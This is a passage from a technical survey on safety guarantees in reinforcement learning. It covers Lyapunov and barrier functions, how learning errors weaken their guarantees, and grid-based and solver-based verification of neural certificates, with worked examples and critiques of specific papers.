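In the running example, let L = |s|, let T be the interval |s| ≤ 0.1, and let Δ = 0.1. At s = 0.8, the agent may choose any action from −1 to −0.9, and it reaches T within eight steps. For |s| above 0.9, no action lowers |s| by 0.1, so the designer would have to accept a smaller Δ or a smaller set of starting states. The theorem does not cover keeping the system in T afterwards.

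For systems with randomness, Perkins and Barto require only that L has an upper limit outside T and that each step has a fixed minimum chance of lowering it by Δ. The agent then reaches T with probability 1, but with no guarantee of how soon, and L may rise on the way. They tested the approach on four simulated control problems and report reasonable performance from the start and faster learning. They acknowledge that a suitable L may be hard to find, and that the restriction may rule out better behaviour.

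### A budget for expected violations

Chow and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based approach to safe reinforcement learning*, build the Lyapunov function from a second critic, which adds up safety costs. Let d(s) be the safety cost of a state, for example 1 for a violation, and let d₀ be the designer's limit on the expected total. The method starts from a baseline policy that meets this limit. L(s) is the baseline's expected total safety cost from s, plus an allowance for each step. The allowance is as large as it can be while keeping L at the starting state no higher than d₀.

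The state-action version is

G(s, a) = d(s) + γ · E[L(s')],

where E is the average over possible next states. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state, the average of G over its actions is at most L(s). Substituting this inequality into itself step after step shows that the policy's expected total safety cost is at most L at the start. As Long and colleagues note, the method works with linear constraints, which keeps the search for a better policy manageable. A 2019 sequel extends it to continuous actions, where neural networks satisfy the condition only approximately.

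In its exact form, the condition applies at every state, but it limits only an average over possible next states. For example, with γ = 1, at a state with L = 0.1 and no current cost, the condition allows an action that leads to permanent safety (L = 0) with probability 0.9 and to a single violation (L = 1) with probability 0.1. One run in ten then leaves the set L ≤ 0.1, so the set is not invariant, even though the expected number of violations stays within a budget of 0.1. The condition rules out violations, apart from events of probability zero, only when the budget is zero.

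### A critic that falls on average

*Actor-critic reinforcement learning for control with stability guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a Q function as a Lyapunov critic, and training pushes its value to fall along the system's path. The decrease condition applies to the average change in the critic's value over one step, taken over the recorded states and the policy's actions.

An average of this kind can hide the states that matter for invariance. Suppose a weak motor limits the actions in the running example to |a| ≤ 0.75. The policy outputs a = −2s, which would take the state to zero in one step, but the motor clips this to its limits. Averaged over states spread evenly across |s| ≤ 1, |s| falls by 0.11 per step.

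Yet |s| rises from every state between 0.75 and 1, and this region alone is enough to break the interval's invariance. Starting at 0.8, the state moves to 0.85, 0.95 and then 1.15, which is outside the interval. Three steps later it breaks the constraint |s| ≤ 3. The large drops near the centre outweigh the rises near the edge in the average, and collecting more data of the same kind would leave that average unchanged.

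### Testing the critic at every step

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, replace the average with a test while the agent is running. After each move, the algorithm looks for new critic weights that meet two conditions:

- the critic's value at the current state and action is at least ν below its value at the last accepted update;
- the value lies between two bounds that grow with the distance from the target, such as fixed multiples of |s|².

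If it finds such weights, the agent takes the greedy action. Otherwise the critic keeps its old weights and a fallback policy acts.

Since the value starts at a finite number and must stay positive, the algorithm can accept only a limited number of updates. With a starting value of 10 and ν = 0.1, it can accept at most 99. After that the fallback policy acts alone, so if that policy always brings the system to the goal, the combined agent does too. Osinenko and colleagues prove this without a model of the dynamics. The guarantee comes mainly from the fallback policy, while the critic determines how much the agent can deviate from that policy on the way to the goal.

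The test applies only to states the agent visits, and it compares values from different versions of the critic. A drop in value may therefore come from the new weights rather than a better state. The lower bound limits this effect, because a state far from the target can't get a low value.

The test also doesn't check where the next action leads. Suppose the algorithm accepts an update at s = 0.8 in the running example and the greedy action is 0. The state then moves to 1.6, from which no fallback policy can recover. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a fallback policy that works from every state, and none exists for this system when |a| ≤ 1. The approach suits systems that a conventional controller can already stabilise from any state, when the aim is to improve performance.

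In simulations with a mobile robot, a standard agent with a similar critic never reached the target. A modified version reached it in some training runs. CALF performed much better than either and also improved on its own fallback policy.

### Learning a separate function from old data

Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, take Han, Zhang and colleagues' idea of averaging over the policy's actions, but train a function G(s, a) that is separate from the critic. The cost critic remains free to pursue the task. For each recorded transition, the training loss contains

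max{0, −G(s, a)} + max{0, (G(s', π(s')) − G(s, a))/Δt + μ},

where π is the current policy, Δt the time step and μ the minimum rate at which G should fall. A further term pulls G to zero at the target. Policy training includes the second penalty as well, so the policy learns to make G fall.

Because G takes the action as an input, the recorded action can come from any earlier policy, and only the next action has to come from the current policy. The Lyapunov density model uses recorded transitions in the same way.

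Each rise now counts separately, so drops elsewhere can't cancel it. In the weak-motor example, with Δt = 1 and μ = 0, the average change in |s| is −0.11, but the average penalty is about 0.03. A loss of zero would mean that G never rises on a recorded transition, although it could still rise on transitions missing from the data.

With μ = 0, the function that is zero everywhere has zero loss but can't certify stability. With a positive μ, the loss can't reach zero because G can't decrease any further at the target. Gill and Constantiescu train with a positive μ and use the version with μ = 0 to check stability. This check is convincing only if someone also confirms that G is positive away from the target.

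Gill and Constantiescu compared five algorithms on a simulated pendulum, with ten random seeds and 100,000 training steps. Their own algorithm reached the highest reward in the fewest steps and brought the pendulum closest to upright. Its function also violated the decrease condition least often along the simulated paths, but some violations remained. On a quadrotor with 13 state variables, a second version of their algorithm matched the best reward of an earlier Lyapunov method and learned faster. They acknowledge that their algorithms have no theoretical guarantee yet.

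### Falling over several steps

Long and colleagues keep the value function of a trained policy and add a correction φ(s), which a neural network learns. This resembles the function λ that Gaitsgory and colleagues add, except that here the correction comes from data. They also relax the requirement that the sum V fall at every step. If s₁, …, s_M are the next M states under the policy, the condition is

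(σ₁V(s₁) + … + σ_M V(s_M)) / M < V(s),

with non-negative weights σ that average at least 1. At least one of the next M values must then be lower than the current one.

For the linear example, looking two steps ahead lowers the bound on the discount factor from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to the true threshold of 1/3. Long and colleagues then tested policies from standard reinforcement-learning methods. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for a pendulum with M = 15, and at all one million for a cart balancing a pole with M = 20. Both tests excluded a small region around the target, where such policies often fail to settle exactly. Because the tests checked only sampled states, they don't prove that the condition holds between those states.

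They also trained policies and Lyapunov functions together, and used formal verification to confirm the condition throughout a region. The volume of that region grew with the number of steps:

| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10% for the other two. When M is above 1, every state in the region still leads to the target, but the system is no longer guaranteed to stay in the region on the way, as Long and colleagues acknowledge.

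For example, suppose a linear system moves the state (x, y) to (2y, 0) and then to (0, 0), and let V = x² + y². With the weights 0.4 and 1.6, which Long and colleagues used for the pendulum with M = 2, V satisfies the condition everywhere except at the target. But a state that starts at (0, 1), on the edge of the unit disc, moves to (2, 0) before it reaches the target, so V rises from 1 to 4 before falling to 0. The state therefore violates a constraint such as |x| ≤ 1.5, even though every state in the disc satisfies it.

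With these weights, a function that falls at every step is

W(s) = V(s) + 0.8 · V(s₁).

In this example, W is x² + 4.2y². Its change over one step is 0.2V(s₁) + 0.8V(s₂) − V(s), which the two-step condition makes negative. The ellipse W ≤ 1 lies inside the unit disc, and a system that starts in the ellipse never leaves it. In their appendix, Long and colleagues propose a weight below 0.2 in place of 0.8, but that can fail. With a weight of 0.1, W rises from 1.4 to 4 in this example.

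## What is left of the guarantee when the learned function is wrong?

A neural network trained on data only approximates a valid state-action Lyapunov function. Let G be a valid function and Ĝ the learned one, and suppose that they differ by at most ε, the learning error, at every state-action pair. Establishing this bound is a separate problem. The greedy policy picks an action â that minimizes Ĝ but may not minimize G.

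### Two errors at every step

Let a* be an action with the lowest G in state s. Then

G(s, â) ≤ Ĝ(s, â) + ε ≤ Ĝ(s, a*) + ε ≤ G(s, a*) + 2ε = V(s) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because â minimises Ĝ, and the other two follow from the error bound. Since V(s') ≤ G(s, â) by the Lyapunov condition, V can rise by up to 2ε per step. If the controller also misses the minimum of Ĝ by up to η, the rise per step can be up to 2ε + η.

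The running example is s' = 2s + a with |a| ≤ 1. With G(s, a) = max(|s|, |2s + a|), the level ℓ = 1 and an error of ε = 0.01, a system that starts at 0.8 has a margin of 0.2 and loses at most 0.02 per step, so it stays in the interval [−1, 1] for at least 10 steps. This worst case can occur. At s = 0.8, the action −0.78 leads to 0.82, which is also its true value. If Ĝ is 0.01 too low for this action and 0.01 too high for all others, no action has a lower learned value, and the greedy policy may choose it. If the same errors recur at later states, the system can leave the interval on the eleventh step.

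Errors rarely combine this way, but when they do, a smaller ε only delays the exit. Without further assumptions, no positive error is small enough to guarantee safety for ever.

The effect of an error depends heavily on the choice of G. The function |2s + a| is also a state-action Lyapunov function for pairs that lead to |s'| ≤ 1, and its value is lower for actions that bring the state closer to zero. With the same error of 0.01, the greedy action from 0.8 leads to a state within 0.62 of zero, then within 0.26, then within 0.02, where the system stays. With max(|s|, |2s + a|), these inward moves have the same value as holding the state still, so even a tiny error can lead to the wrong choice.

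### Slack that absorbs the error

To get a guarantee for all time, suppose that W is a non-negative function of the state and that some action always gives W(s') ≤ βW(s), with a contraction factor β below 1. Let

G(s, a) = W(f(s, a)) / β.

The best action then has G(s, a) ≤ W(s), so by the argument above the greedy choice from Ĝ gives

W(s') ≤ β(W(s) + 2ε).

The two sides are equal at W = 2βε/(1 − β), which is 0.18 when β = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If W is above this level, each step reduces the excess to at most β times its previous size. If W is at or below the level, it remains at or below it. For any higher level, the set where W is at or below that level is also forward-invariant, as long as the contraction holds throughout the set.

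In the running example with W = |s|, the lowest next value for |s| above 0.5 is 2|s| − 1. This is at most β|s| exactly when |s| ≤ 1/(2 − β), so a stronger contraction is available only on a smaller interval:

| β | Contraction holds for \|s\| up to | Level 2βε/(1 − β) for ε = 0.01 | Largest tolerable ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
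| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.005 |

With β = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the level lies outside the interval where the contraction holds, so there is no guarantee. With β = 0.98, the level is exactly at the edge of the interval. A designer who knows that the error is at most 0.01 therefore gives up only about 2% of the largest safe interval, compared with about a sixth for an error of 0.1.

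### Relaxing the filter and tightening the constraint

The error may also leave a safety filter without any acceptable action. Suppose B is a barrier function for which some action always gives B(s') ≤ βB(s). B is zero on the boundary of the safe set, so the condition guarantees only that some action there has a true value of at most zero. That action's learned value may be as high as ε, and the test Ĝ(s, a) ≤ 0 would then reject it.

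*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* solves this by relaxing the test to

Ĝ(s, a) ≤ (1 + β)ε / (1 − β).

The first of its two theorems on learning errors covers functions learned by regression from a known B, where G(s, a) is the larger of h(s) and B(s')/β. It requires β below 1 and an error of at most ε at every pair. The set that the filter keeps is B(s) ≤ 2βε/(1 − β), the same level as for the greedy policy. From any state in this set, the best action has a learned value of at most

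2βε/(1 − β) + ε = (1 + β)ε/(1 − β),

so it passes. Any action that passes has a true value of at most 2ε/(1 − β), and multiplying by β gives B(s') ≤ 2βε/(1 − β). The next state is in the set too.

This set is slightly larger than the zero sublevel set of B. The designer has to construct B for the tighter constraint h(s) + 2βε/(1 − β) ≤ 0 so that the extra states still meet the original constraint.

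In the running example, with B(s) = |s| − 0.9, β = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the filter accepts learned values up to 0.09 and keeps the system within |s| ≤ 0.98. At s = 0.98, the action −1 leads to 0.96 and has a true value of 0.075, so it passes whatever the error. |s| may exceed 0.9, but the contraction still holds between 0.9 and 0.98 and offsets the errors there.

*State-action control barrier functions* had earlier placed the slack inside the set. In its contractive version, from every state in the set, some action brings B to −λ or lower. Let G(s, a) = B(f(s, a)), and let ε bound the error in the learned function Ĝ. If λ is at least 2ε, a filter can use the stricter test Ĝ(s, a) ≤ −ε. The best action passes because its learned value is at most −λ + ε, which is no more than −ε. Every action that passes has a true value of at most zero, so the safe set stays as designed. For B(s) = |s| − 0.9,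 λ is 0.1, which allows errors up to 0.05.

To build such a function, the paper tightens the limit by λ for each step into the future, so a state t steps ahead must satisfy h(s) + tλ ≤ 0. One step later, each remaining state in the plan is one step closer and its limit is looser by λ, so the same plan's worst value is at least λ lower. The plan ends in a small set already known to be contractive.

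### What the vehicle study checked

The second theorem of He and colleagues covers functions learned from an expert policy π. It allows each condition that links G to q, the function that marks the safe states, to fail by up to ε:

- Ĝ(s, π(s)) ≤ βq(s) + ε;
- q(s') ≤ Ĝ(s, a) + ε for every available action.

The filter's test is the same as before, but the safe set is now the set of states where q(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − β). This set must not be empty. To meet the physical constraint, q must also satisfy q(s) ≥ h(s) + 2ε/(1 − β) for every state s.

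In their vehicle study, He and colleagues used β = 0.1 and found that the two conditions above and the non-empty set requirement held at all training samples with ε = 0.083. The safe set is then the set of states with q(s) ≤ 0.184, and the filter accepts learned values up to about 0.10. They had tightened the constraint by 0.2 during training, slightly more than the 0.184 the theorem requires.

The paper does not report a check of the last condition, the lower bound on q, although the guarantee depends on it. Training works against this condition because it only requires q to be at least zero outside the expert's safe states and otherwise makes q as low as possible. A state inside an obstacle with q = 0.1 would satisfy the training condition and still count as safe. Tightening the constraint changes which states must have a non-negative q but does not raise q above 0.184 in those states.

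Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can be from the true average, is used to extend the results from the samples to all states. Its standard form requires samples that are independent of the function being tested, but the training samples are not independent of the learned function.

The same tightening also affects different quantities differently, because the constraint function takes the largest of several terms, including position, speed and squared distance to an obstacle. Subtracting 0.2 narrows the permitted speeds from between 0 and 1 to between 0.2 and 0.8, so the vehicle is no longer allowed to stop. An obstacle of radius 0.5 would grow to a radius of about 0.67. Any tightening above 0.5 leaves no permitted speed at all. With ε = 0.083, this happens once β exceeds about 0.67. He and colleagues plot non-empty learned sets for values of β up to 0.8, but at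 0.8 the theorem could cover them only if the error were at most 0.05.

Their analysis leaves out the function that reinforcement learning learns from the undiscounted recursion, for two reasons. That function guarantees only that the value need not rise, so β is 1 and the levels in both theorems become infinite. The recursion is also not a contraction, so the learning error may be unbounded. Their main comparison used this function, so its safety rates give little evidence of how well the two theorems work in practice.

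### Learning and safety need opposite factors

It would be natural to fix both problems by adding a factor to the recursion. With a factor φ, the backup becomes

G(s, a) ← max{h(s), φ · min over a' of G(s', a')}.

At a solution, some next action gives a value of at most G(s, a)/φ. To pull the system back when G is positive, φ has to be above 1, and the contraction factor is then β = 1/φ. However, each backup also multiplies earlier errors by up to φ. If every fit adds an error of up to δ, the two effects compare as follows:

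| φ | Possible error after 20 backups | Next value, when G is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.9δ | Up to 1.25 times as high |
| 1 | 20δ | No higher |
| 1.25 | 343δ | At most 0.8 times as high |

Learning converges when the factor is below 1, but the value can then grow along the path. Raising the factor above 1 gives the safety proof slack but can make the learning errors grow without bound. The contractive method of 2023 avoids this conflict by planning only a fixed number of steps ahead.

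In the Lyapunov density model, φ is the discount factor γ, and h is replaced by the negative log density, E(s, a). The discounted solution is

min over later actions of (max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗE(sₜ, aₜ)).

If this value is at most ℓ, the controller can ensure only that E(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ γ⁻ᵗℓ. With γ = 0.99, a lower limit of −5 on the log density at the start loosens to −13.7 after 100 steps, which allows a density almost 6,000 times lower. Discounting makes future densities below 1, including those of the rare pairs that matter here, count as higher than they are. Kang and colleagues state in a footnote that discounting makes densities far in the future count as lower, which would be cautious, but this is true only of densities above 1.

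A designer who fixes the level in advance can avoid this drift. Subtracting ℓ from E before learning gives

min over later actions of (max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ(E(sₜ, aₜ) − ℓ)).

The factor γᵗ is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of any term. If a best sequence exists, the result is at most zero exactly when the controller can keep E at or below ℓ forever. The zero sublevel set is therefore exact for every positive γ, but the designer can no longer choose the level after learning.

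But the shift leaves no margin for error. On a path that stays safe, each term is zero or negative, and the discounted terms approach zero as t grows. Their least upper bound is therefore zero, so every safe pair has value zero, whether deep inside the set or at its edge. Every unsafe pair has a positive value, but discounting can make it tiny, as it did for the total cost of violations. In the running example with h(s) = |s| − 3 in place of E − ℓ, and h capped at 1, all states with |s| ≤ 1 have value zero, and the state 1.001 has a value of 0.0002 with γ = 0.5.

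If Ĝ may be off by up to ε, the test Ĝ(s, a) ≤ −ε could reject every safe action. The test Ĝ(s, a) ≤ ε accepts every safe action but may also accept a state-action pair from which the system cannot recover, whatever actions follow.

### Error bounds for the Lyapunov density model

Kang and colleagues give their own guarantee for an imperfect function. They use ε_ls instead of a maximum error over all pairs. This is the largest average error of any fit during training, with each pair weighted by its probability in the training data. It is closer to what training can control, because a network may be badly wrong on pairs that rarely occur in the data.

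Their first result bounds the average error of the final function. After many backups, it is at most

R · ε_ls / (1 − γ),

where R is a property of the system and the data that they call recoverability. They define it as the largest factor by which the density can increase along any path that starts from a pair in the data. The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the errors of successive backups, each discounted once more than the next.

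A controller needs to know the error at the particular pair it is about to choose, not the average. If the average error is x, a pair with probability p can have an error of x/p. The second result therefore divides by the density threshold c. Suppose that the density estimate is exact and the controller starts with a pair for which Ĝ(s, a) ≤ −log c. For every later time t, some sequence of actions then gives

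log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ · (log c − R · ε_ls / (c(1 − γ))).

Because of the division, even a small average error weakens the guarantee a lot. With log c = −5, γ = 0.99 and R = 1, its smallest possible value, an average error of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed log density from −5 to about −20 at the first step, and to −54 after 100 steps. For the guaranteed log density to fall by no more than 1 at the first step, the average error has to be below 0.00007.

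The appendix also bounds ε_ls by a term that falls with the square root of the number of transitions and another that depends on how well the network can fit the backup. With the 8.5 million transitions of the hopper dataset and a highest negative log density of 10, the first term alone is at least 0.04 even if its logarithmic factor, which grows with the complexity of the network, is 1. The bound shows which quantities affect the error, but it can't certify a controller of this kind.

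The guarantee also establishes only that a good sequence of actions exists. Nothing ensures that the learned policy will find that sequence, or that any action will pass the test at the next step. Kang and colleagues note that the guarantee renews whenever the controller commits to a new action, but this requires an action that passes. The relaxed filter of He and colleagues does guarantee such an action, but it requires a bound on the error at every state-action pair.

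The result as stated also applies only to discrete probabilities. For continuous states and actions, which the experiments use, the appendix instead gives a bound on the volume of the set of state-action pairs where the error is large.

The proof has a more serious problem. To bound the average error, Kang and colleagues replace the probability of a starting pair with R times the probability of the pair reached t steps later. This step needs a bound on how much the density can decrease along the path, but R measures how much it can increase. They also describe the one-step version as measuring a decrease, although its formula measures an increase.

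A system with two pairs shows that the stated bound can fail. Pair A has probability 0.99 and leads to pair B. Pair B has probability 0.01 and leads back to itself. The density never increases, so R = 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every fit is exact at A but 1 too low at B. The average fit error is 0.01, and the bound on the final average error is 0.10. But the backup passes the error at B on to A, where the value ends up 0.9 too low, so the true average error is 0.90. This error is dangerous because a value that is too low makes A look safer than it is.

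Inverting the ratio would fix this example, but not cases where many paths merge. Suppose that 100 pairs each have probability 0.01 and all lead to one of the 100. Every density ratio is then 1, inverted or not. If each fit is 1 too high at the shared pair, the value there rises from 4.6 to 10, which raises the values of the other 99 pairs to 9. The average error is 4.4, but the bound is again 0.10.

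A valid version of the bound has to compare the probability that the system is at a state-action pair after t steps, counting all paths that lead there, with the probability of that pair in the data. In both examples this ratio is 100, which raises the bound to 10. Most of the practical conclusions still hold, but the constant may be much larger than R, and it is infinite if the relevant paths reach pairs outside the data.

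Kang and colleagues also derive a bound for a planner that tests only the density. The bound needs additional assumptions about smoothness and gives no guarantee beyond the planning horizon. Within the horizon, errors in the dynamics model can grow with the instability of the system. The running example doubles differences at each step, so after 10 steps the bound multiplies the model error by 1,023. The learned function avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't rely on predicted states.

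### Random disturbances

The guarantees of He and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues assume a deterministic system. The contraction argument extends easily to disturbances of limited size. If a disturbance can raise W by at most d per step, the level becomes

(2βε + d) / (1 − β).

With β = 0.8, ε = 0.01 and d = 0.05, this is 0.33, well inside the interval |s| ≤ 0.83 where the contraction holds.

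Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so no bounded set can be permanently invariant. Suppose each step of the running example adds such noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if the controller could always aim for zero, the next state would fall outside |s| ≤ 1 with probability of about 0.086%. Under any policy, the chance of staying inside is at most about 42% over 1,000 steps and 0.02% over 10,000.

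The designer can still limit the probability of leaving the safe region within a given time. *Propagating Lyapunov function* (2012) explains that in a random system, a Lyapunov function only needs to decrease on average, not along every path. *Stochastic Lyapunov Functions and Asymptotic Stability in Probability* (McAllister and Rawlings, 2021) sets out the corresponding theory for discrete-time systems.

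Suppose that W is non-negative and that, as long as W is below ℓ, its average next value is at most W(s) + k. The probability that W reaches ℓ within T steps is then at most

(W(s₀) + kT) / ℓ.

The bound follows from stopping each run as soon as W reaches ℓ. After T steps, the average of W over all runs is at most W(s₀) + kT. W is at least ℓ in every stopped run, so the share of runs that have stopped is at most (W(s₀) + kT)/ℓ. If k = 0, W is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current one, and the bound W(s₀)/ℓ holds for all time. A greedy policy with a learned function adds 2ε to k, by the same argument as in the deterministic case.

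The usefulness of the bound depends on W. For example, suppose the policy a = −1.5s halves the state at each step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. With W = s², k is 0.0025. For a system that starts at zero, the bound on the probability of leaving |s| < 2/3 is 5.6% after 10 steps and exceeds 100% after 178. With W = exp(100s²), the same argument gives a bound of less than one in a trillion over a million steps. But this function ranges from 1 to about 2 · 10¹⁹ on the interval, so a network could hardly learn it with a small absolute error.

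### When the function jumps

A small disturbance of the state changes W only slightly if W is continuous. If W has jumps, a system that is stable without disturbances can lose that stability under arbitrarily small ones.

Suppose a policy moves a state (x, y) at distance r from the origin to (0, r) if x is not zero, and to the origin if x is zero. Every path then reaches the origin within two steps. The function that equals r on the y-axis and 2r elsewhere falls by at least half at each step, a contraction factor of 0.5. But if a disturbance pushes the state sideways by 0.001 after every step, the state never lands exactly on the y-axis. A system that starts off the axis at distance 1 therefore never makes the move to the origin, and always stays at least that far away.

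The contraction argument still holds here, but it is useless because a sideways push of 0.001 doubles W, which makes d as large as r.

Model predictive control can lose its stability guarantee under arbitrarily small disturbances, even when the model is exact. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) shows that this can happen when there are constraints on the state or on the end of a short plan. The disturbed system can fail to settle even though it stays strictly inside the region where the planning problem has a solution. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) connects such failures to jumps in the optimal value function and proves that a continuous value function rules them out, even if the policy jumps. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*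 (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) cites this work as the reason robustness needs its own proof.

Jumps in a function also limit how accurately a network can learn it. The usual networks are continuous, so somewhere near a jump their error is at least half the jump's height. In the running example with h capped at 1, the reachability value B* jumps from −2 to 1 at |s| = 1, so every continuous approximation is wrong by at least 1.5 somewhere near the edge, no matter how much data it is trained on. The barrier function |s| − 0.9 has no jump, so a network can approximate it as closely as the proofs require, but its safe set is slightly smaller.

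## How can a learned function be checked before it is used?

A bound ε on the learning error helps only if someone can establish it, which is difficult for a neural network. A designer can instead test the learned function G directly. For every pair (s, a) with G(s, a) ≤ ℓ, some next action a' has to give

G(f(s, a), a') ≤ G(s, a).

The system stays in the sublevel set of G at a chosen level ℓ if, from every state in the set, the next value of G is at most ℓ. Every state in the set must also meet the constraint. If G passes both checks, it doesn't matter how far it is from any other valid function.

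The condition contains f, so the designer needs a model to check it everywhere. Recorded transitions show f only at the recorded pairs.

### Why "some next action" is hard to check

A program that searches for a counterexample must find a state-action pair after which every next action gives a value above ℓ. One bad next action is not enough, so for each candidate pair the program has to minimise G over a'. With a neural network, this inner problem is non-convex.

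Fixing a policy μ removes the inner search over next actions. The condition becomes G(s', μ(s')) ≤ ℓ, where s' = f(s, a), and any pair (s, a) that violates it is a counterexample. Proving this condition also proves the original one, because μ(s') is one of the available next actions.

Checking the function with a particular policy μ can give a smaller set. In the running example, s' = 2s + a with |a| ≤ 1, the function max(|s|, |2s + a|) is valid up to level 1. Suppose μ pushes the state towards zero with actions of magnitude at most 0.9. From s' = 1, the next state is then at least 1.1, so the check fails at level 1. It passes only up to level 0.9, although a better policy could keep the larger set.

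Most published checks simplify further. They test a function W of the state under one policy, so the action disappears from the problem altogether.

### Grids and Lipschitz constants

A computer can test only finitely many states, but a limit on how fast a function changes extends the result to the states in between. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance τ changes its output by at most Lτ. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use a grid on which every state is within τ of a grid point. At each grid point in the sublevel set, they require

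W(f(s, π(s))) < W(s) − Lτ,

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the change in W over one step. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state can use up at most Lτ of the drop, so W falls there too. (A state near the edge of the set may have its nearest grid point outside, so a program should test those points as well.)

They build L from the constants of W, f and π:

L = L_W · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_W.

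For W = |s| and the policy a = −1.5s on |s| ≤ 2/3, the Lipschitz constants are 1, 2 and 1.5, which gives L = 6. The actual change in W, −0.5|s|, has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.5. With τ = 0.01, the test requires W to fall by more than 0.06, so it fails for |s| ≤ 0.12, where W falls by at most 0.06.

A finer grid shrinks this gap but can't eliminate it. W is never negative, so it can't fall by Lτ from a state where it is already below Lτ. For safety alone, W doesn't have to decrease, and a designer can require only that its next value be at most ℓ − 5τ. Ten grid points are then enough to prove that the interval |s| ≤ 2/3 is forward-invariant. The check fails for the interval |s| ≤ 1 on every grid, because even the best action at its edge leaves no margin.

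The same argument can handle "some next action" without a fixed policy. At each grid pair, the program looks for an action a' with

G(f(s, a), a') ≤ ℓ − L_G · L_f · τ.

That a' then works for every pair within τ of the grid pair, and different grid pairs can use different a'. However, the grid now has to cover actions as well as states.

Berkenkamp and colleagues allow f to be partly unknown and model it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each pair. Their theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within a stated distance of the prediction for all pairs at once. The test uses an upper bound on W over that range. The learner can safely try any pair for which this bound is at most ℓ, because the next state then stays in the set.

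Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, starting from a model with the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning. But for the experiment they narrowed the uncertainty ranges, which then held with high probability at each state separately rather than at all states simultaneously, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't fully apply. They also acknowledge that the grid scales badly with the number of state variables.

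### Searching a network for counterexamples

A grid ignores the structure of the network. Many networks consist of linear layers with ReLU units between them, which turn an input z into max(z, 0). Each unit is either on, and passes z along, or off, and outputs zero. If z lies between a negative number m and a positive number M, four inequalities describe the output y exactly, with a variable b that is 0 or 1:

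y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M · b, y ≤ z − m · (1 − b).

Each ReLU unit, y = max(0, z), can be encoded as linear inequalities with a binary variable b. The inequalities force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. A solver for mixed-integer linear programmes can then search for a state that violates the Lyapunov condition. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units each has 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns. Solvers rule out most of them in bulk, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

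*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) extends this to dynamics that are not piecewise linear. The method divides the region into boxes and bounds f between two linear functions in each box. These bounds can produce false counterexamples, in which case the program splits the box, but they can't rule out a real one.

The solver is slow, so it runs only after a fixed number of training updates. During those updates, a learner adjusts W and the policy together, while a quick gradient search supplies states that violate the conditions. Any counterexample the solver finds stays in the training set permanently. The loop ends when the solver proves that no counterexamples remain. On the pendulum, this procedure took 8 seconds on average and always succeeded. Without the gradient search, it took over 300 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs.

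The solver skips a small box around the target, where numerical problems arise, and checks that W decreases only outside it. The system therefore provably reaches the box but may not settle at the target. The system can also leave a region even if W decreases throughout it, so Wu and colleagues choose a level below the lowest value of W that the system could reach just outside the region.

| System | State variables | Time | Verified share of the region |
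|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 s | 11% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 10 s | 22% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | up to 1.6 h | 0.13% |
| Drone in a plane | 6 | 13 h | 0.02% |

The last column shows the reported set sizes, taken as volumes, divided by the volume of the region. Geometry explains some of the decline, since even a ball that touches every side of a six-dimensional box fills only 8% of it. The rest reflects how hard it was to find a function that passes the check.

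Later work has improved on these figures. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, replace the gradient search, which returns isolated points, with decision trees that outline whole regions of violations. They verify a barrier function under a fixed backup policy:

| System | State variables | Verified share of recoverable states | Final check | Total time |
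|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 3 s | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 52 s | 21 min |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 45% | 5 s | 33 min |
| Model race car | 4 | 62% | 9 s | 29 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 70 s | 29 min |

A state counts as recoverable here if the backup policy meets the constraint from it for 100 steps. This excludes states from which only a better policy could meet it. With the gradient search, the robot arm case took more than two hours on average, and the verified share was 49%. In both versions, the final check takes about a minute at most, and nearly all the time goes into finding a function that passes it.

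The solver works on a neural approximation of the dynamics, and the proof assumes that this approximation is exact inside the safe set. A test with the race car in a physics simulator, with a steering delay and disturbances, suggests that this assumption matters a lot. The backup policy alone collided in four of five runs, although under the verified model it should never leave the set once inside. The safety filter had no collisions in five runs, but Clement and colleagues also made the car brake whenever its predicted state fell outside the set, which the proof doesn't cover. Five runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate as high as 45%.

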